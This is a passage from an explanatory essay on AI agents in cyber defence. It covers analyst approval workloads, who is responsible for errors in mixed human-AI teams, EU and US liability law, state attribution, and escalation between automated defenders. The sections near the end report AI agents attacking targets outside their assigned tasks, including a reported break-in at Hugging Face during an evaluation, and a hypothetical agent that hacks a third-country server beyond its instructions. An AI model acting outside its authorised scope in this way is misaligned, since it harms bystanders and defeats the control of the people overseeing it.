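This leaves no time for breaks, telephone calls or any other work. The fastest of the three main users at the university SOC needed a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket, even with an agent that collected the evidence. At that speed, the hospital's team would finish about 190 requests and leave 410 unfinished.

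Requests also come in bursts, particularly during an attack. If 60 arrive at once, three analysts who spend 2.4 minutes on each need 48 minutes to clear them. CrowdStrike estimated that intruders take 29 minutes to spread. To finish in that time, the analysts would have to spend less than a minute and a half on each request.

Other security vendors share Aubley's impatience with human approval. In *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, Witts (2026) reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer considers a human in the loop too slow for many defence processes when AI agents are attacking. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) raises similar doubts about human approval at companies that will soon run thousands of agents. Google Cloud sells security products, but that doesn't change how many decisions a person can review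 in a given time.

Evidence is mixed on the further claim that approval becomes a formality. Bono's analysts seem to have spent about two minutes on each email, close to the hospital's 2.4 minutes, and they still questioned malicious verdicts. (His table gives these times in seconds, but only minutes make sense.) However, they judged only 25 emails, and their pay depended on accuracy as well as speed. Analysts at the university SOC also rejected nearly half of the actions their agent proposed, but they had far fewer tickets to handle. Neither group had to approve requests at this pace through repeated eight-hour night shifts.

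Requiring approval before action would also miss some mistakes even if reviewers had more time. An agent requests approval only when it proposes an action, so when it wrongly classifies an alert as harmless, nobody receives a request. In Bono's trial, analysts were least careful about these verdicts.

### What can keep approval meaningful?

Experiments provide little evidence that giving analysts more information improves their decisions with AI. In the meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. That average covers many designs and tasks, so some explanations may still help. But the analysts in Bono's study had both the agent's reasons and a reasonably accurate statement of its error rates, and they still missed nearly half of the attacks it had cleared.

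Analysts could also form their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Research cited in *ContextBuddy* found that delaying the recommendation can reduce overreliance, but can also lead people to ignore good advice, especially if they are experienced analysts who distrust AI. Each delay would also take time that a SOC with 600 requests doesn't have. Leaving out the recommendation, as Singh and colleagues did, may work better for difficult cases than for routine ones.

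Dividing the work has more support, although the evidence is thin. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, these teams outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The much larger productivity gain that Bono reports also came mostly from dividing the work. He recommends letting the agent close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts usually agree with the agent and he sees little benefit in showing them these emails.

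His own figures suggest that this goes a little too far. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them phishing, and the agent catches 96. If it also raises 24 false alarms, it closes the other 880 emails, including the 24 attacks it missed. In the trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54% of the attacks it had missed, so reviewing all 880 emails would find about 13. At two minutes an email, each attack found would take a little over two hours of work. That is a long time to spend on a nuisance email, but well worth it if the attack would have led to ransomware in a hospital.

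The hospital could review a random sample instead. If it checked 88 of the 880 closed emails each week, it would catch only one or two of the missed attacks, but after a few months it would have a useful estimate of how many the agent misses. The reviewers should not see the agent's verdict, since seeing it made analysts overlook the attacks in the trial.

Dividing containment actions by how much harm a mistake would do, in line with the earlier threshold calculation, would also reduce the number of approvals. If 540 of the 600 requests concern laptops and ordinary accounts, the agent could act on those under supervision with veto. The analysts would have 60 requests left, with 24 minutes for each, minus the time they spend supervising the rest. No trial described here has tested this arrangement, and it would fail if the agent sorted the requests badly, for example by treating the account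 that runs the imaging server as an ordinary one.

A SOC could also use Bono's method to routinely test the people who approve requests. It could occasionally insert a proposal it knows to be wrong, block it from taking effect, and record whether analysts approve it. If analysts reject nearly all of these proposals at 100 requests a shift but only half at 600, the SOC would know that 600 is more than they can review reliably.

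## Who is responsible when a mixed team gets it wrong?

At 3:05 one morning, the hospital's agent proposes isolating the imaging server and reports a 92% probability that an intruder is using it. The analyst has dozens of other requests waiting and approves this one after six seconds. The supposed intruder is a maintenance firm that had borrowed the radiographer's account to move old scans to a new archive. Isolating the server leaves the emergency department without scans for four hours, ambulances take patients elsewhere, and one stroke patient receives treatment two hours late.

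Five parties contributed to this mistake. The table continues the invented case by setting out what each of them knew and controlled.

| Party | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The request, the score and a one-line reason, but not the maintenance work | Whether to approve, with about two minutes for each request |
| Security chief | That analysts approved most requests in under ten seconds | Which actions needed approval, and how many requests reached each analyst |
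| Hospital management | That the agent had allowed the hospital to employ fewer people at night | Budget, staffing and backup arrangements for scans |
| Product vendor | That only 60% of its alerts with scores above 90% were real | The agent's instructions, the display of the score and the timing of updates |
| Model developer | That its model overstates its confidence, as it had warned customers, but not that a hospital was using it | The model's training and terms of use |

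Responsibility has three parts. Moral blame depends on whether somebody acted badly, given what they knew and could do. Legal liability determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty, and some laws impose it on people who did nothing blameworthy. The duty to explain is the duty to tell patients, a regulator or a court what happened. People expect an explanation after a failure, according to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but more complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible.

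Liability, blame and the job of explaining what happened can fall on different parties. The hospital may owe the stroke patient compensation even if the security chief deserves most of the blame, and perhaps only the vendor can explain the 92%.

### Could it be nobody's fault?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody deserves the blame. His argument has five premises:

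1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she is responsible for how she uses it. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it follows, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a particular case.
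4. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast, has information she lacks or would cost too much to watch.
5. People will keep using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

More and more harms will therefore occur without anyone having had enough control to be fairly blamed. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The system has to experiment to learn, so the delay is not a manufacturing defect, and nobody in the building chose it.

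The fourth premise fits the hospital well. Matthias thought that a human checker could not close the responsibility gap, because nobody would need the machines if an expert were available to control each one. The hospital provided a checker but gave her far too little time to check.

The third premise fits less well, because many agents built on language models do not retrain themselves while they work. Their behaviour varies with what they read, but the vendor decides when to replace the model and can test a fixed version on thousands of old cases before releasing it. The hospital's vendor could not have predicted this particular mistake, but it knew how often the agent's high scores were wrong.

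Matthias thinks such statistics do not help to assign responsibility, because knowing how well most lifts perform does not guarantee that one of them will avoid an error. But a person can be to blame for taking a known risk without foreseeing the exact harm. Suppose the agent proposes isolating the server six times a year with scores above 90%, and the analysts approve every proposal. If 40% of these proposals are wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is

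1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%

Nobody could have known which night it would happen. Anyone with the vendor's figures could have known that it probably would.

When an AI product fails because of an ordinary bug, responsibility is relatively easy to trace, even if the product also contains a model that nobody fully understands. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that its Copilot assistant had summarised confidential emails for weeks, despite labels that should have prevented this. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, attributes the failure to a coding error.

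Even if Matthias is right about blame, victims can still receive compensation. He notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. But he discusses moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the gap look wider than it has to be.

### What would count as control?

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that good design can prevent responsibility gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Being present does not give a person this kind of control, nor does pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on, and the analyst's six-second approval was little more than such a reflex.

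They set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If those had been different, it would have behaved differently. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. For the hospital's agent, tracking would require at least the following:

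- if somebody had authorised the copying, the agent would not have treated it as theft;
- if patients urgently needed the server, the agent would have required stronger evidence before proposing to isolate it.

The agent failed on both counts because it had no access to the maintenance schedule and its instructions didn't cover patients. Wood makes a related distinction between trusting a machine's performance and trusting it morally. A weapon may reliably find enemy vehicles without accounting for civilians nearby. Similarly, an agent that never mistook maintenance for theft would still fail the tracking condition if it ignored the emergency department.

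Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that the same person must meet both requirements. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume its commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this example meets both requirements, so there is arguably a responsibility gap.

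Something similar may have happened at the hospital. The vendor's engineers know that a score of 92% is unreliable but think the decision belongs to the customer. The security chief accepts that the decision is the hospital's but trusts the score. Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility depends on why he didn't know the score was unreliable. If the vendor published its figures and he never read them, he could have understood the system and is responsible for using it as he did. If the vendor hid the figures, much of the responsibility moves to the vendor.

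Responsibility can also come from an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is to blame because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people who rely on a system have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check possible. By that standard, the most important decisions at the hospital came months before the six-second approval, when the security chief set up the approval process and the vendor designed the display.

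On their account, people can control a system without approving its every action, by limiting where it operates or what it can encounter. For example, separate lanes could keep automated cars away from cyclists whom the cars cannot handle safely. The hospital could keep recent scans on a second server that the agent cannot reach. An agent that acts alone within such limits might be under better human control than one whose proposals an exhausted analyst always approves.

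People can still disagree about which reasons a system should respond to and how reliably it must do so. The two conditions are also more useful for preventing a responsibility gap than for deciding who should be held liable once one exists.

### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for the failure of a system she barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

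One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as intended but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

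The operators had made serious mistakes, but so had others. The accident began with a clogged filter, part of a problem that managers had long ignored. Managers had also told maintenance workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspaper headlines nevertheless blamed human error. The presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", although its report also described systemic problems at the plant.

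Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family within weeks, and prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

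The hospital's analyst is in a similar position. The log shows only her name beside the word "approved", and the vendor can truthfully say that its product did nothing without human consent. Requiring approval before action can therefore protect the vendor from blame even when it does little to protect patients. The survey ITPro covered suggests many analysts have reason to worry about this.

Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The nearest person can also be the right one to blame. If the analyst had had 20 minutes and no other work, and still had not called the radiology ward, she would deserve much of the blame.

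On the facts in the table, though, the security chief and the vendor deserve more blame than she does. The chief knew analysts were approving requests almost automatically and could have changed the process. The vendor knew its scores were misleading and displayed them anyway. Hospital management also deserves some blame if it cut night staff without asking how the remaining analysts would cope. The model developer deserves the least, since it had warned its customers and did not know about the hospital. Matthias's argument fails here because several people had enough knowledge and control to prevent the mistake, even though none could have predicted it exactly.

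### Does EU law require human oversight of a security agent?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers almost everything that went wrong at the hospital. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties had not yet taken effect in late 2026.

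They will probably not cover the hospital's agent even after they take effect. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The entry does not mention hospitals, and under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital creates no duties, but courts use it to interpret the rest of the law. Other provisions cover software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and AI in certain medical devices, but the hospital's agent is neither.

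The word "solely" leaves some room for argument. A system that watches a power station for intruders and also shuts off machinery at dangerous pressures might still count as a safety component. But the exclusion depends on a tool's purpose, regardless of its power, so an agent that can disconnect an imaging server falls outside the oversight rules, as does one that only reads logs.

Csernatoni and Pawlak criticise the Act for having no separate category for AI agents. They also think European rules place too much weight on the companies that develop models and too little on the organisations that deploy them. Approval before sale suits products that behave the same way every time, but an agent that passes a test today may behave less safely next month or in another setting. They recommend continuous monitoring, firm limits on what agents may do, logs of their actions and a way to suspend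 them.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, places duties on organisations that deploy security tools, including most medium-sized and large healthcare providers. Article 20 requires their management bodies to take training, approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. EU countries must also make it possible to hold managers liable if the organisation breaches Article 21, which requires it to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers and those that could interrupt its services.

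A single wrongful shutdown would not prove that the hospital had breached Article 21. Its managers would be in a weaker position if they had approved the agent without asking what would happen if it isolated the wrong server. National law determines what their liability involves. The directive also leaves in place each country's liability rules for public institutions and officials, so managers of a public hospital may face different consequences from managers of a private one.

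NIS2 also requires the organisations it covers to explain serious incidents. Its definition of an incident includes events that make services unavailable, so an outage the hospital caused itself could qualify. If the disruption is severe, Article 23 requires the hospital to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notification.

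To write that report, the hospital would need to know which version of the model was running, what data it had read and who or what sent the command to isolate the server. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that this is difficult in practice because many systems do not clearly distinguish agents from human users. If the agent sent the command through the analyst's account, the command would appear in the log as hers.

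### Can a company blame its AI system?

A California law, AB 316, has applied since January 2026 to cases where a plaintiff claims that AI caused harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. If the hospital were in California, this would apply to the hospital, the vendor and the model developer.

AB 316 does not make any of them automatically liable. The stroke patient would still have to prove, for example, that the hospital was negligent and that its negligence caused the injury. Defendants can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or argue that somebody else was at fault. The vendor cannot blame the agent, but it can still blame the analyst who approved the shutdown, so AB 316 does not prevent a moral crumple zone. The analyst is unlikely to have to pay the patient personally, because employers are usually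 liable for harm that employees negligently cause at work.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for the patient to sue the vendor. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for injuries their defective products cause, even if they were not at fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer like the one in Matthias's lift example could not escape liability just because the machine had taught itself the behaviour that injured someone.

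The patient would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts may presume some of this if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law to recover its own losses.

### What has happened to security chiefs?

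Two American cases have made security chiefs worry about personal liability. The first concerned Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief in 2016, when hackers stole data about roughly 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers 100,000 dollars through a programme meant for people who report security flaws, had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data, and hid the breach from the Commission.

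In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation of the company and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him 50,000 dollars. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

The other case followed a Russian espionage operation that hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but let through those about a security statement on the company's website. The Commission dropped the rest of the case permanently in November 2025.

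A jury convicted Sullivan for hiding a breach, and the surviving claims against Brown concerned what the company had told the public. Neither man was punished for misjudging an alert or failing to stop an intrusion. The two cases suggest that the hospital's security chief would take a greater legal risk by hiding the agent's role from investigators than by using the agent, but they cannot establish a general rule, and other countries' laws differ.

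### Who paid for the CrowdStrike outage?

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is the closest real case to the hospital's shutdown, although it did not involve an AI agent. On 19 July, the company sent a faulty update to its security software, which has deep access to customers' computers. Customers had no chance to approve the update beforehand. It needed a 21st input value, but the software supplied only 20, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, including some in hospitals.

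Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after a faulty CrowdStrike update. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia and said it had lost more than 500 million dollars. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta limited what it owed, and its lawyer had earlier put that limit in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. She pointed to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. At that stage she had to decide only whether Delta would have a case if its allegations were true.

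Other people affected by the outage did worse in court. In 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a case brought by stranded passengers because federal airline law overrode their claims. In January 2026 the same judge dismissed a lawsuit by shareholders because they had not adequately alleged that CrowdStrike intended to deceive them. None of these rulings found the company liable for the outage.

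The hospital could face a similar dispute over its contract. Suppose the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, $200,000, and the wrongful shutdown costs $2 million. The hospital would have to bear the other $1.8 million unless it could avoid the limit, for instance by proving gross negligence where contracts cannot exclude liability for it. The limit also gives the vendor less reason to correct a misleading score.

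### When is an agent's act the act of a state?

A military cyber unit might use an agent similar to the hospital's. If that agent damages computers in another country, the legal question is whether its state is responsible. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. They attribute conduct to a state in several situations:

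- an organ of the state, such as its armed forces, carries it out (Article 4);
- a person or company carries it out while exercising governmental authority that the law has given them (Article 5);
- a private person or group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8);
- the state later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

The articles do not mention AI agents. On the most natural reading, an agent is a tool of whoever deploys it, so what a military unit does with an agent counts as the state's conduct. The state could not avoid responsibility by showing that the agent had exceeded its orders. Article 7 already makes states responsible when officials acting in their official role exceed their orders, and it would be strange if a state could avoid this rule by replacing the official with software. Csernatoni and Pawlak also conclude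 that states remain legally responsible for the cyber operations they deploy, even if an agent chooses its own targets.

If the hospital is private and its agent breaks into a foreign computer, the break-in would not normally count as an act of the state. A public hospital is a harder case, because it may be a state organ or exercise governmental authority. A state may also breach a duty of its own if it knows that somebody is using its territory to harm another state and does not take reasonable steps to stop it. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies in cyberspace.

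Governments can hide their responsibility more easily when they use contractors. Csernatoni and Pawlak warn that private companies working with governments may be among the first to use offensive AI agents, which would blur the line between state operations and commercial experiments. In a 1986 case about armed groups in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice ruled that a state is responsible for a particular operation by such a group only if it had effective control over that operation. That test is difficult to apply if a government gives a contractor only a general aim and the contractor's agent chooses the targets, and the government could use this uncertainty to deny responsibility.

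Legally, who is behind an operation matters more than how much of the work a machine did. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to carry out 80–90% of an espionage campaign in 2025. Even if the figure had been 99%, China's responsibility would depend on whether the people directing Claude were state officials or acted under the state's instructions, direction or control. Csernatoni and Pawlak expect agents to make such links harder to prove, because thousands of agents can act for one person without revealing who that person is.

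Besides attribution, the injured state has to show that the conduct broke an international obligation. For some obligations, that depends on what the responsible state knew or intended. An agent's log might record how the agent selected a hospital's server but not whether any official intended or expected it to.

### What military rules leave out

Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, is the US Department of Defense's best-known policy on autonomy. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not specify how much human judgement a cyber agent requires. The law of armed conflict and other military rules still apply to cyber operations.

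Dotterrer and colleagues at West Point found that no organisation had specifically addressed the new problems that autonomous AI creates in cyber operations. Recent US presidents had encouraged the use of AI in cybersecurity through executive orders but not produced new policies, laws or authorities for its use in cyber operations. Dotterrer and colleagues name three unsolved problems: assigning responsibility for autonomous actions, keeping those actions proportionate at high speed, and complying with legal standards designed for human reasoning.

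The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. If an agent selects targets without supervision, it is unclear who has made these judgements. But Dotterrer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that an agent may not always need a person in the loop to act in the spirit of this law, and that agents might avoid errors people make under stress. If so, people could exercise control beforehand by limiting where and how the agent operates, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, though a person would still have to answer for those limits.

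Dotterrer and colleagues suggest the human oversight requirements in the EU's AI Act as one starting point for better rules. However, the Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Csernatoni and Pawlak see this as a serious omission because some of the most powerful cyber agents may appear in this area.

Governments also cannot leave it to AI companies to set the limits. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, in February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance within the United States. The defence department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI received a military contract within hours. A government that overrides a developer's restrictions, or finds a supplier with fewer of them, takes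 on more of the responsibility for how it uses the model.

Csernatoni and Pawlak want high-risk deployments to require political approval and a documented risk assessment. This would establish in advance who accepted the risk and what they knew. The hospital could adopt a smaller version by requiring its security chief and a senior doctor to sign an assessment before the agent can propose isolating the imaging server. After a wrongful shutdown, investigators would have a record of that earlier decision as well as the analyst's six-second approval.

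## How can a defensive decision start or worsen a conflict?

The wrongful shutdown of the imaging server harmed the hospital's own patients. If the agent had instead broken into the foreign machine to delete the stolen files, it would have harmed whoever owned that machine, and their government might have responded. Whether this counts as conflict escalation depends partly on how the other side sees it. Morgan and colleagues' definition, quoted in a Hoover Institution (2020) presentation, requires the action to cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, and a defender can do that without knowing the threshold exists.

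### From watching to retaliation

The table arranges possible responses to the theft of the radiographer's password by how far they reach beyond the hospital's network.

| Response | In the hospital's case | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Leave the account open and record what the intruder does | The hospital |
| Containment | Disable the account or isolate the server | The hospital |
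| Sharing evidence | Send the foreign address to the police and other hospitals | The hospital, sometimes under a legal duty |
| Public accusation | Name the group or state behind the theft | The hospital or its security company, but only a government can accuse on behalf of a state |
| Disrupting the attacker's servers | Have the foreign machine switched off | A hosting company, a court or the police |
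| Entering the attacker's systems | Break into the machine and delete the files | A state |
| Retaliation by other means | Impose sanctions, expel diplomats or use military force | A state |

When a response would disrupt somebody else's machine, someone outside the company normally makes the decision. A hospital, for example, can ask a hosting company to switch off a server but cannot force it to. The FBI has its own programme for court-authorised remote surveillance and disruption, according to Mondaq's *Declassified*, a summary of the bureau's 2026 cyber strategy. Of the groups that carry out cyberattacks, only states can claim to do so legitimately, as Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a review of the arguments about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

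Active defence means taking defensive measures beyond one's own network, which can include entering the attacker's systems. The term is open to interpretation. Defense One (2026) reported that federal contractors at a large security conference in San Francisco in March 2026 talked about "disruption", "cyber effects" and "defensive operations", but still had questions about where defence ends and offence begins.

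A limited response can be more dangerous than one that reaches further. A government may provoke a rival more by accusing it publicly than by quietly deleting a few files. Even sharing evidence can do harm if the evidence is wrong, for example by leading fifty hospitals to automatically block an innocent clinic's address.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the connections came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and American officials suspected Iraq. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an 18-year-old in Israel who had helped them.

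AI played no part in this mistake. The timing made Iraq a natural suspect, and the traffic's route through the Gulf seemed to fit, although an intruder can send traffic through almost any country. The United States did not retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, and investigators had time to find the real culprits.

A faster response could have led the defender to act against Iraq, which would have seen an unprovoked attack and might have retaliated. Iraq's denials would have been unconvincing, since a guilty government would also have denied the intrusions. The two governments would already have been in a dispute over a real attack by the time investigators reached California.

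Attribution also has a base-rate problem like the one that makes most alerts false. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency carries out 2% of intrusions into hospitals. It uses a particular hacking tool in 80% of its operations, but the tool has leaked, and other intruders use it in 5% of theirs. If the hospital finds the tool on its server, the probability that the agency is responsible is

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 25%

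The tool is good evidence, since it raises the probability that the agency is responsible from 2% to 25%, but somebody else is still three times as likely to be responsible. An AI agent that blamed the agency based on the tool alone would be wrong in most such cases. An intruder could also use the tool to get the agency blamed.

Experienced investigators make these mistakes too. Nick Carr, who ran Microsoft's intelligence work on cybercrime and ransomware for almost four years, says that few organisations can consistently attribute criminal operations correctly, and that some government agencies cannot (quoted in Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). An AI agent may collect the available clues in minutes, but the decisive evidence may come from a payment record or an informant that investigators find weeks later.

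### When defence looks like preparation for attack

A state can identify an intruder correctly and still misjudge what the intruder wants. International relations scholars use the term security dilemma for a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

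1. A state that wants to know what attacks a rival is preparing may break into the rival's networks to find out.
2. To keep learning, it needs hidden access that lasts for months or years.
3. The same access would make it much easier to damage those networks later.
4. If the rival discovers the intrusion, it can see the access but not the purpose. The safest assumption is that an attack is coming.
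5. The rival breaks into the first state's networks to learn more or to be ready to strike back, and the first state faces the same uncertainty.

Both states in a conflict can honestly describe everything they did as defensive. Sometimes, though, an intruder intends the access as a threat. According to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), the United States revealed in June 2019 that it had planted dangerous malware in Russian electricity grids as a deterrent. A Russian engineer who found the malware could not have told from the code alone whether the United States meant to use it.

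The choice of target can indicate an intruder's purpose better. In 2024, US agencies accused a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, of hiding in the networks of American energy, water and transport companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. One of their reasons was that such targets made little sense for ordinary espionage. China denied the accusation. The purpose of an intrusion into a military command network is harder to judge, because the network is valuable to both spies and attackers.

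Scholars have not settled how dangerous this is in practice, and Beckerman (2022) asks in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?* whether the dilemma exists at all. A team of humans and AI can at least avoid making it worse by not overstating the evidence. The logs may show only that a foreign service has access to a network. If an AI-written summary describes this access as "preparation for an attack", it adds a claim about intent that the logs do not support, and an official who reads only the summary will not know that the claim is unsupported.

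### Two automated defenders

Automated systems could misjudge each other in this way within minutes, whereas people need longer. Suppose two electricity companies, North and South, trade power across a tense border. Each has a defensive system that is allowed to act outside the company's network in an emergency, which is more authority than companies normally have.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
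| 3:00 | A criminal who controls a server at South uses it to guess passwords at North. |
| 3:01 | North's system blocks the server and scans it to find out what it is. |
| 3:02 | South's system classifies the scan as preparation for an attack and blocks all traffic from North. The block also cuts the data link that the companies use to balance their power flows. |
| 3:03 | North's system registers the lost link and raises its estimate of a coordinated attack from 40% to 90%. Its emergency rule now applies. |
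| 3:04 | North's system breaks into South's server and stops the password-guessing program. |
| 3:05 | South's system detects the break-in and floods the machine it came from with traffic. North's control room needs that machine for readings from its substations. |
| 3:06 | The readings stop. Each system sends its own government an automatic report of a foreign attack on the electricity grid. |
| 3:12 | The analysts on call log in. |

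The analysts at each company find an accurate record of hostile acts by the other. They could probably work out within an hour that a criminal had started the exchange, but both governments would have spent most of that hour dealing with reports of an attack.

The worst mistake came at 3:03, when North's system treated the lost link as new evidence of an attack, although South had cut the link in response to North's own scan. A person might have made the same mistake, but might also have called South before breaking into its server.

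A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose each response is k times as forceful as the one before. If the first act has a force of 1, the force after n responses is

kⁿ

If k is 0.8, the tenth response has only about a tenth of the force of the first act, and the exchange dies out. If k is 1.5, it has about 58 times the force. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis describe the same difference as one between negative feedback, which pushes a system back towards its original position, and positive feedback, which pushes it further away. A telephone call between the companies could bring k below 1, but only if it happens early enough. Systems that respond once a minute can take ten actions before anyone calls, while officials who respond once a day have time to call before the second.

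In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly warn of "flash wars" that move too quickly for people to oversee, but say that fully autonomous cyber war between AI systems is not yet possible. Their paper offers little direct evidence about how likely such a war is. The invented exchange needs less advanced technology, but it depends on the authority the companies gave their systems. If neither system had been able to act outside its own network, the exchange would have ended with the blocks. Losing the data link would still have been a nuisance, but neither company would have broken into the other.

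Defenders have reason to want such authority, because some attacks move quickly. When the FBI launched a campaign for network defenders in late November 2026, an official said attackers using an automated tool had sometimes gone from choosing an organisation to gaining privileged access to its systems in under three hours, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. The bureau advised organisations to decide beforehand who may act in an emergency and to require human approval for important decisions by AI tools. Cutting off a stolen account within minutes may well be necessary, but a company seems less likely to need to break into a foreign server that quickly, since containing the intrusion on its own network usually gives it time to ask the authorities.

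### An agent outside its authority

An AI agent can also cause a dispute even when the people in charge have correctly identified the attacker. Suppose a military cyber unit authorises an agent to delete stolen hospital files from a criminal's server. The agent finds that the criminal has moved the files to a university server in a third country. Its instructions cover only the first server, but its tools also work on the second, so it breaks in and deletes the files there.

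The government of the university's country sees an intrusion by a foreign military and cannot know that nobody ordered it. The foreign state could explain that its software acted by itself, but a state that had ordered the intrusion would say the same. Even if the government believes the explanation, it may conclude that the other state cannot control its agents and that more intrusions will follow.

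In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that a leading model had sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task in simulations. This has also happened outside simulations. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that the stakes would be much higher if agents exceeded their instructions during operations against real adversaries. Such agents could damage bystanders' systems, interfere with another operation by their own side or draw states into a military confrontation.

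### Why have cyber operations rarely led to wider conflict?

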